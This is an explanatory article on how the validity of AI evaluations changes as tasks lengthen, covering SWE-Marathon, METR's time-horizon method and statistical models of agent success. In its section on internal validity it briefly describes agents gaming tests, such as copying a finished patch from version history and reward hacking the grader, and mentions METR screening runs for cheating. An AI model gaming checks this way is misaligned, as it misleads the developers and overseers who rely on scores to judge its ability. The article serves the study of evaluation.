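# How the validity of AI evaluations changes as tasks lengthen from single answers to multi-day agent runs

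## What a test score claims, and what changes when the task is long

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system an input, grades the output by a rule, and reports a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests that can be run on many systems. Developers rely on the scores when they decide what to release, and funders and regulators read them as evidence of what AI can do. For years, evaluators asked a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots, which reads and writes text) one question and graded one answer. In newer tests, they give the model tools and leave it to work for hours on a job that would take a person days or weeks. The result is still reported as a percentage, but it is much harder to know what that percentage is evidence for.

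A chemistry exam of 1,000 multiple-choice questions is about as easy to interpret as these tests get. Every model reads the same words and has only the question and its training to work from. The examiner knows the right answer beforehand, so grading means comparing two letters. Running the exam again costs very little, so anyone who doubts the result can check it. A wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next, so ordinary statistics can put an error bar on the total. Short tests do have problems, but a sceptic knows where to look for them. For example, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that questions leak into training data, and a correct answer is little evidence of ability if the model has already seen it.

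### Twenty jobs, each weeks long

Almost none of this holds for the 20 programming tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark that Desai, Hu and colleagues published in June 2026. The task writers estimated that each would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours, but nobody timed a human doing the work. Eight tasks require porting, extending or reproducing existing software, such as rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for running programs across many machines. Five require a working clone of a familiar product, such as Slack or Excel. Another five are machine-learning engineering tasks, and two are optimisation problems.

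Desai and colleagues tested 13 configurations, each combining one model with software that lets it act. Six were commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The other seven put different models into the same open-source program, Terminus 2. Each configuration tried each task five times, for a total of 1,300 attempts. The time limit was two to ten hours, depending on the task. No configuration succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. The models date from the first half of 2026, so this figure will become outdated as newer ones replace them.

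The logged attempts used an average of 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The median was only 7.6 million, because a few very large runs, the largest using 877 million, raised the average. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the total. The rest is mostly text they reread, because the software feeds the instructions and accumulated results back to the model at every step, and these tokens are counted again each time.

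### One run, from instruction to score

One of the 20 tasks asks for a C compiler, written from scratch in the programming language Rust. (A compiler turns the text of a program into something a machine can execute.)

The *harness* is the infrastructure that hosts the attempt. It starts the environment (here, a software container with visible suites of about 780 test programs), launches the agent, records what happens and calls the grader at the end. A model on its own can only produce text, so it needs a *scaffold*, the software around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory and rules for when to stop. The model and scaffold together make up the *agent*. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the loop repeats, sometimes thousands of times, until the agent signals that it is finished or time runs out. One complete attempt is a *run*.

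The *grader* is whatever turns the result of a run into a score. For the compiler task, the grader runs the submission on roughly 900 programs, including a suite the agent has never seen, and compares its behaviour with that of gcc, a standard compiler. It also checks that the submission is not just a wrapper around gcc. It grades the files the agent left behind, not the steps that led to them, and a single mismatch means a score of zero, the same as for writing nothing. In one run, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.7 was passing 778 of the 780 visible tests near the end of its time, submitted, and scored zero.

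These terms are not standard. The distinction here between scaffold and harness follows *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), but *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "harness" for the scaffold, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses both "agent harness" and "evaluation harness". It helps to check which one a paper means, because the scaffold is part of what the test measures, whereas a crash in the evaluation harness is unrelated to the agent's ability.

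### What the exam had and the run lacks

In the compiler task, only the opening instruction is fixed, and it specifies the outcome but not the method. Each command the agent issues changes the files, and so changes what the model reads next. By the third hour, two runs of the same agent may be debugging quite different compilers. Desai and colleagues also list some less visible sources of drift, including randomness in text generation, the harness's scheduling and cache behaviour.

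The agents can also look up information during the task. Fourteen of the 20 tasks allow internet access, and much of the software the agents have to reproduce is public. In the six offline tasks, the agent can still search its file system for anything useful.

It is less clear whether the answer is known. Each of the 900 test programs has a correct behaviour, but there is no single correct compiler to compare the submission with, since two good compilers might not share a line of code. The grader therefore checks only the behaviours its author thought to test. For several of the product clones, Desai and colleagues added a second grader, an AI agent that opens the product in a browser and tries to use it. One Slack clone passed every backend check even though users could not get past the registration window. Graders can also reject good solutions. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test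 that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

A single long run can cost hundreds of dollars and a full sweep of SWE-Marathon tens of thousands, so Desai and colleagues recommend it for occasional use, not day-to-day development. Most groups that doubt a result will therefore not rerun it.

The 1,300 runs are 65 attempts at each of 20 tasks, so any claim about programming in general rests on only 20 independent samples. The steps within a run aren't independent either, because a wrong design choice in the first hour affects everything built on it.

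### Task length is not running time

*Task length* means the time a skilled human needs, but "a 400-hour task" is easily misread as one on which the agent works for 400 hours. The shortest SWE-Marathon job is estimated at 40 hours, four times the longest limit any agent got. Some gap is normal. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by a nonprofit that evaluates AI, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. People can misread METR's *time horizon* in the same way. It is the task length at which METR's statistical model predicts that an agent will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR (2026) lists this misreading first among the measure's limitations.

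A task's length also depends on whether the work can be split up. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. A long task is one that nobody can trivially split, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. That dependence between steps, for which hours are just a convenient proxy, makes long runs hard to evaluate.

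Chen and colleagues instead define a task's horizon as the number of actions it requires. They distinguish this from how much text a model can attend to at once and from whether a system retains information between steps or sessions, two properties that people often confuse with it. A model with a short context window can complete a many-step task if its scaffold keeps summarising the history. Ranking tasks by number of actions can also give a different order from ranking them by human hours, because an hour of hard thought may end in a single action while an hour of form-filling takes hundreds.

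### Consistency, and three kinds of validity

*Reliability* is how consistent an agent's results are when it repeats the same task. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds in 75% of runs (pass@1). It succeeds in three runs out of three only about 42% of the time (pass^3), since 0.75³ ≈ 0.42, but it succeeds at least once in three runs more than 98% of the time (pass@3). The same agent can therefore look unreliable or nearly perfect depending on which rate is reported.

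An average success rate can also hide how consistently an agent performs on each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. If each attempt at the variable tasks were a coin flip, the agent would average 50% and pass three times in a row on 37.5% of all tasks. An agent whose every attempt at every task was a coin flip would also average 50%, but would pass three times in a row on only 12.5%. The two agents would have the same pass@1, though someone choosing which jobs to delegate would much prefer the first.

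*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still cover too little of its target. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability the evaluator means to measure. The term comes from psychology; *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes it from a 1955 article by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who held that the issue arises whenever a test stands in for a quality that no one can measure directly. Software engineering ability, unlike length, is such a quality. Desai and colleagues class 13 of the 20 tasks in SWE-Marathon as clones or reproductions, so an agent that is excellent at rebuilding documented products could score very well even if it were hopeless at working out what a customer needs. Its score would then be a poor measure of software engineering ability, though a sound measure of rebuilding.

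Evidence of validity comes in several forms, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out for agents. The tasks should cover the whole ability, not just the part that is easy to score. The scores should predict some outside criterion, such as performance in deployment. They should also correlate with scores on related tests but not with scores on unrelated ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied this last check to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. The difficulty it met is that hardly anyone has validated the existing benchmarks, so a new test may correlate with an old one that is itself invalid. Long tasks make the check even harder, because it needs many systems with scores on many tests, and each set of scores is expensive.

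*Internal validity* is whether a score reflects ability on the test rather than shortcuts, faults or obstacles in it. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that "fixes" a bug by copying the finished patch from the project's version history. The tests pass even if the agent understands nothing about the bug. Reward hacking, where an agent raises its score by exploiting the grader or the test setup, also makes the score overstate ability. A missing tool or a needlessly strict grader lowers the score and makes a capable agent look weak.

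*External validity* is whether ability shown in the test carries over to real use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on work inside the company. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. A benchmark made up of monitoring tasks would have been a good guide to the checks but a very poor one to the coding, even with no fault in the benchmark itself.

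METR raised this question about its own tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found little evidence of slower progress on somewhat more realistic work but could not rule it out for the full range of what software engineers do. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also included tasks that call for judgment. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

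Whether a flaw in a test threatens internal or external validity depends on the claim being made. Kirgis and colleagues consider a test of hacking skill that cuts agents off at a small token budget. If the evaluator wants to know what the model can do at all, the cut-off distorts the measurement, which is a problem of internal validity. If the claim is only about that model with that scaffold on that budget, the measurement is sound, and the remaining question is whether the result holds at other budgets, which is a matter of external validity.

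### From score to usefulness

People who cite a benchmark usually want to make a claim about real work, so they must infer an ability from the score, then usefulness from the ability. Kirgis and colleagues add a further step, from ability to safe deployment, because an agent can reach the right result through actions that no one would tolerate in practice. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks overstate ability because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, but that they also understate it because an agent that could do the job may fail when it runs into a CAPTCHA.

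Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that checking each step separately is not enough to show that the steps connect. Suppose one study shows that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and another shows that a law firm's memos are sound when a research tool drafts them and lawyers review them. Both studies may be right, but the first doesn't support the second because they concern different systems doing different work. For two findings to form a chain, Reynolds requires that they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or that separate evidence bridge the difference. Reynolds concedes that existing validity theory already has room for this requirement. The paper contributes a procedure for finding the gaps, which is needed in AI because developers, evaluators and users each hold a different piece of the evidence.

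These mismatches can occur in more ways when runs are long. A SWE-Marathon score describes one model in one version of one scaffold, working alone, not told its time limit, on a task with hidden tests. A company that puts the same model in another scaffold, gives it a week and has an engineer check on it every morning has changed the object and the conditions. If the company wants code that its staff can maintain, it has changed the outcome as well. Reynolds follows the educational-measurement theorists Michael Kane and Samuel Messick in holding that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation of a score and never to a test alone, so whether SWE-Marathon is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

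### From question-and-answer tests to open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues arrange current methods along a gradient of five levels. The first two are single-turn questions and open-ended chat. The third is agent benchmarks that record only the outcome, and the fourth adds log analysis, in which evaluators also examine the recorded inputs, actions and outputs. The fifth is what they call *open-world evaluations*, in which evaluators give agents a very small number of long tasks in real settings and judge them mainly by closely reading what they did. In the authors' own trial, for example, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store.

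The boundaries between levels are not sharp. Kapoor and colleagues place an evaluation by whether it runs among live users and services, how long and interdependent the work is, how many tasks there are, whether humans may step in when the agent hits an irrelevant obstacle, and whether the conclusions come from reading logs or from one aggregate number. The same tasks can also change level when they are graded differently. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for expert human graders, but most people see results from a version graded by a language model.

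An open-world evaluation comes closer to measuring the ability that decision-makers care about, and it can show what an agent achieves at its best. But it can't be reproduced exactly or rank agents cleanly, because with one or two runs, luck can outweigh the difference between systems. SWE-Marathon is a step short of an open-world evaluation. It still uses a container and an automatic grader, and no human helps the agent, but its tasks are as long as many open-world ones, and Desai and colleagues had a language model help audit the logs of all 1,300 runs.

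## Human working time as the measure of task length

SWE-Marathon's task writers estimated how long an expert would need for each task. METR pays skilled people to do many of its tasks, times them, and then calculates how long a task can get before an agent fails half the time. It wanted a unit that would outlast any single benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's time-horizon paper, points out that models master new benchmarks so quickly that no single one can usefully compare GPT-2, from 2019, with o1, from 2024. Hours of human work can, at least in principle, be used to compare them.

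### From timed people to a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that each task usually has about four human attempts.

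METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another takes eight, and a third gives up after ten. METR excludes the third person's time, so the task's length is the square root of 2 × 8, which is four hours. The ordinary average would be five hours, since it gives more influence to one very slow worker.

None of these people has worked on the project before, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take someone who does it every day. It suggests reading "two hours" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

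METR then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. Next, it launches six independent runs on each task of a separate test set, roughly 1,000 runs in all, and scores each as a pass or a fail. (Alexander Barry's March 2026 METR note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* gives eight as the typical number of runs per task.) Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may have cheated, several people review the flagged runs and decide the scores, and METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens. The runs need about a day in theory, but the process takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair.

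METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here t is the length of the task in minutes and p is the probability that the agent succeeds. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It equals 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80% (odds of four to one). On the right, log₂(t) goes up by one each time the task doubles in length, so each doubling lowers the log-odds by b. The constant a is the agent's log-odds on a one-minute task. METR chooses the a and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar ones, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so 16 variants of one puzzle count as much as four unrelated tasks.

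Setting the left side to 0 and solving for t gives a 50% horizon of 2^(a/b) minutes. Setting it to 1.39 gives an 80% horizon of 2^((a − 1.39)/b) minutes.

Values of a = 3.9 and b = 0.41 come close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026. They give a 50% horizon of 2^9.5 minutes, or about 12 hours, and an 80% horizon of 2^6.1 minutes, or about 70 minutes. The same curve gives the agent a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 81% on a one-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. An agent with a 12-hour horizon therefore still fails nearly one in five tasks that take a person an hour. Because the curve slopes so gently, a small error in its height moves the 50% horizon by hours.

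METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, though many users would find one more relevant. Estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### Few long tasks, and fewer timed ones

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had successfully completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. No task is longer than 30 hours.

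Measured human times for long tasks are scarce partly because they are expensive to collect. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Paying more people doesn't always help, because a task that everyone fails yields no completion time. Measured times are therefore scarcest for the hardest tasks, which are the ones that matter for evaluating the strongest models.

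Barry estimated how large the errors are by comparing the times of people who had completed the same task, and by comparing estimates with times that METR measured later. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore plausibly take anywhere from four to 64 hours.

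These errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks, because sorting tasks by estimated length tends to put overestimated ones at the top. An agent that solves a task labeled 20 hours gets credit for 20 hours, even if the task would take a person eight. Barry expects these errors to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models and to lower 80% horizons in general, because 80% horizons are more sensitive to tasks that take longer than their labeled time.

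Estimates of an agent's time horizon become imprecise when the agent can solve most of the longest tasks in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four that it solved reliably.

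METR calculates the interval by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its data, refitting the curve, and repeating this many times. Because there are so few hard tasks, some samples contain hardly any that the agent failed, and the fitted curve then crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite. This is why the interval can reach 66 hours even though the agent was given no task longer than 30 hours. The lower end, 5.3 hours, is based on much more data.

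On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

### How much the analysis changes the number

Barry wrote the March note after METR found a mistake in its own method. The fitting procedure had included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too flat, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry then tried other choices that an analyst could reasonably have made. These are Barry's results for Claude Opus 4.6 (the 8 h 20 min is worked back from his noise-corrected figure):

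| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| One common slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in task length | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, Barry made the agent's record strictly better, yet its horizon fell by a quarter. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on those tasks make a gentler curve fit better. The gentler curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Some of the 12 hours therefore came from Opus 4.6 occasionally failing at trivial work.

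Forcing every model to share one slope avoids much of this. Barry compared methods by hiding a family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the hidden results, and the shared slope gave the best predictions. That is a good reason to prefer the shared slope's estimate of about eight hours to the published 12.

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from five public machine-learning optimisation tasks that METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks the gains are real, since Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation in general. But if four tasks can shift the horizon by almost five hours, the mix of subjects in the suite matters as much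 as the length of its tasks.

The correction for errors in task length is the least certain. Barry added extra random error to the lengths, which raised the horizon, then extrapolated backwards to guess the horizon with no error. He suggests a reduction of about 30% for the best models but can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. A cruder check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

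All the figures in the table fall within METR's published interval, though the last one barely does. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any choice of curve.

Corrections can also raise the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for failed human attempts, which raised horizons by 28–47%. If several people gave up on a task, it is probably harder than the times of those who finished suggest. But METR's point about new hires implies that the horizons are too high for anyone comparing agents with experienced staff. The adjusted horizons measure partly different things, depending on whose working time is used and how likely those people are to finish, so no single corrected figure can replace the 12 hours.

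### An hour of difficulty is not the same everywhere on the scale

METR's formula treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 AIs and METR's 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and pupil ability together. They replaced METR's straight line in log₂(t), where t is human time, with a smooth curve fitted to the data. The curve is the same for all the AIs and can take any shape on which longer tasks are never easier.

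The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is on average hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

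When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on task families left out of the fit, their curves did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, which are models of the GPT-4 era. For most individual AIs the difference is too small to be sure of, so the evidence for the curves comes from the pooled results. For the strongest AIs the curves nearly match the straight line, so the flat stretch isn't a reason to doubt the estimate for Opus 4.6.

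Longer tasks call for caution because METR's curve assumes a straight line and can't reveal a bend, and the line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levelled off again between, say, 40 and 400 hours, a modest improvement in a model could raise its horizon from 40 to 400 hours in a single release. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, real progress would barely raise the horizon.

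Human time is strongly related to AI success on METR's software tasks overall, but it may predict difficulty poorly in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite two examples. When METR tried to extend the method to video understanding, the time people needed had little correlation with whether AIs succeeded, and a 2026 study of labour-market tasks by Mertens and colleagues also found a weak relationship. Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's software tasks represent the work people care about, which their statistics can't test.

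### Why the trend is firmer than its points

The best-known result from this method is the doubling time of horizons, which METR first estimated at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. METR estimates each agent's horizon without using the agent's release date, so the method doesn't assume exponential growth. Up to March 2025, an exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

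METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known, even when it comes from a single attempt or an estimate. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain, which widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. If METR's workers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals usually differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

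A doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons, so multiplying every task length by the same factor doesn't change it. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and on a chart with a logarithmic axis the whole line moves up but keeps its slope. The error would still affect forecasts of when agents will reach a given horizon, such as one working month. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 moves that date about five months earlier if METR's estimates are too short, or later if they are too long.

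An error in a single model's time horizon also matters less because the range across models is so wide. The horizon doubled between seven and eight times from the first version of GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Halving the Opus figure would remove only one of those doublings.

Nguyen and Fithian found further support for the trend. Their method uses each AI's results to give it an ability score that has no unit of time. After simple rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of rising ability on software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

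This protection fails when the error depends on task length. ErnestScribbler describes one such error, which outsiders can't check for without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they should, recent models look weaker than they are, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one. Errors in estimated lengths could also bend the trend line, since the lengths of most long tasks were estimated and those of most short tasks were measured.

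Changing the tasks has moved the trend by more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did. With the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The choice of period matters even more, since the same suite gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Errors in timing human work thus have fairly little effect on the doubling time, but it depends on which tasks and years are included.

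### Tasks too long to time

In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities models need for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some of these abilities are still growing exponentially. The update adds tasks *estimated* to take people far longer than those in the original suite.

Longer tasks extend the upper end of the scale, but their estimated times are harder to trust. Barry could measure the error in earlier estimates, a factor of four, only because someone later completed the same tasks while being timed. Estimates for tasks that nobody has finished can't be checked this way. If the same error applied, the true time for a task estimated at 40 hours could be anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

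In March, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year agents would have time horizons above 100 hours on software tasks like those in METR's older suite. But she thought her colleagues might struggle to create new tasks of that kind that were hard enough to measure this. If new tasks differ from the old ones in more than length, an hour of human work on one suite may be harder for an agent than an hour on the other, and the time horizons won't be comparable. Anyone who plots both on one chart should test at least some models on both suites, as METR did with 14 models in January.

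Cotra raises a problem that better timing wouldn't fix. METR intends its long tasks to be impossible to split trivially, but human work tends to get easier to split as it gets longer. A day's work on a simple browser game is hard to split because the parts keep affecting one another, but a month-long software project splits fairly well, and a team with a design document and a list of tickets may finish it sooner than one person would. Many projects of several months may be collections of tasks that last a few weeks each. Their total hours would then measure the amount of work but be a poor guide to how difficult any of it is.

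If long projects could be completely divided into shorter tasks, an agent that could reliably handle 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a long project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that never gets written into the individual task descriptions, and dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that 50 people could finish in a week would then count as a week's work, regardless of their total hours.

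## Predicting long runs from short ones

Long tasks are expensive to run and hard to time, so evaluators want to test agents on short tasks and predict their performance on long ones. This requires a rule for how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The simplest rule treats a long task as many short ones in a row.

### From one step to a whole task

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a mistake on one step doesn't change the odds on any other. If a single mistake ruins the result, the agent succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

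If p is an agent's accuracy per step, setting pⁿ equal to a target success rate s gives n = ln(s)/ln(p), the number of steps the agent can manage at that rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. An agent with 99% accuracy per step reaches 69 steps before its chance of success drops to a half, and an agent with 99.9% reaches 693. On a test of single steps, the second agent would score only 0.9 percentage points higher.

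Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of human working time. If only total length matters, a two-hour task is exactly as hard as two one-hour tasks in a row, so the success probability S must satisfy S(t₁ + t₂) = S(t₁) × S(t₂). The only falling curves that do this are exponentials:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon, h, behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of eight hours has about a 0.14% chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, no matter how much it has already completed. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so this agent has a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour day of work and a 25% chance of completing two. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, with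 one free parameter instead of two, though he had not yet compared them with a formal test.

### One horizon, several forecasts

Gus Hamilton (2026) tried a third curve on METR's data, the Weibull curve from survival analysis, which can be written as S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k). When k = 1, it is the same as Ord's curve. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1.

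All three curves can describe an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours. This is what they predict for it, using a logistic slope of 0.6 per doubling and a Weibull k of 0.6:

| | Constant failure rate | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 92% | 82% | 86% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 12.5% | 26% | 28% |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
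| 99% horizon | 7 min | 25 s | 2.4 min |

Twenty-four hours is three half-lives, so the half-life model gives a success rate of 1/2³, or 12.5%. On the logistic curve, 24 hours is log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 doublings beyond the horizon, which lowers the log-odds by 0.95 and gives a success rate of 28%. Someone deciding whether to hand over jobs that take three eight-hour days would therefore expect one success in eight under the first model and more than one in four under the second, although both start from the same horizon. At 80 hours the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 100.

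METR's published horizons don't fit a constant failure rate well. A constant rate would make the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons a sixth to a quarter as long. For Claude Opus 4.6, a constant rate would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's published figure is about 70 minutes.

Choosing between the Weibull and logistic curves is harder. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. This is because the curves nearly coincide in the middle, and the data at the ends are too sparse to separate them. Estimates at 99% reliability therefore depend on the part of the curve that the data constrain least.

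### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Taken at face value, this means an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. The result persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

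He may have given up the constant failure rate too soon, for a reason he put in a footnote to the first paper. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 32 hours on half of all tasks and two hours on the harder half, with a constant failure rate on each task. It would pass 45% of eight-hour tasks and 30% of 24-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that gave 45% at eight hours would give only 9% at 24. The average success rate falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half, even though the agent doesn't improve as it works.

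Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. Any Weibull curve with k below 1, and any logistic curve of METR's type with a slope below about 0.69 per doubling, could come from a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising failure rates. More data of the same kind wouldn't show how the failure rate changes within a task.

Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether the failure rate changes as the work goes on. If the rate is constant within each task, passing two separate four-hour attempts is as likely as passing one eight-hour attempt. If the rate rises, passing the eight-hour attempt is less likely, because the agent is more likely to fail in the second half. Zhao therefore compared how often METR's agents passed a task twice with how often they passed tasks of twice the length. None of the main analyses found a failure rate that clearly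 fell. In the older of METR's two data releases, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising rate.

In the newer release, the same pattern appeared for nine of the ten strongest models, but it disappeared for all ten when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that a four-hour task is like the first half of an eight-hour one, which METR's data can't confirm. The pattern could also arise because difficulty for the agent grows faster than human hours do. Telling the two explanations apart would take experiments that cut the same task off at several lengths and run each version repeatedly. For now, METR's data don't support the view that agents become less likely to fail as a run continues.

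### Repairs and inherited mistakes

Steps in real work aren't independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the chance of success. An agent that sees a test fail can fix the bug, so one mistake need not ruin the run and pⁿ is too pessimistic. For the original time-horizon paper, METR's staff read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an early GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that had failed. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people repair more of their errors than models do, though pooling workers of different ability would produce the same pattern.

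On the other hand, mistakes remain in the files and in the text that the model rereads. Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of the text with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers. Every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts within 15 turns.

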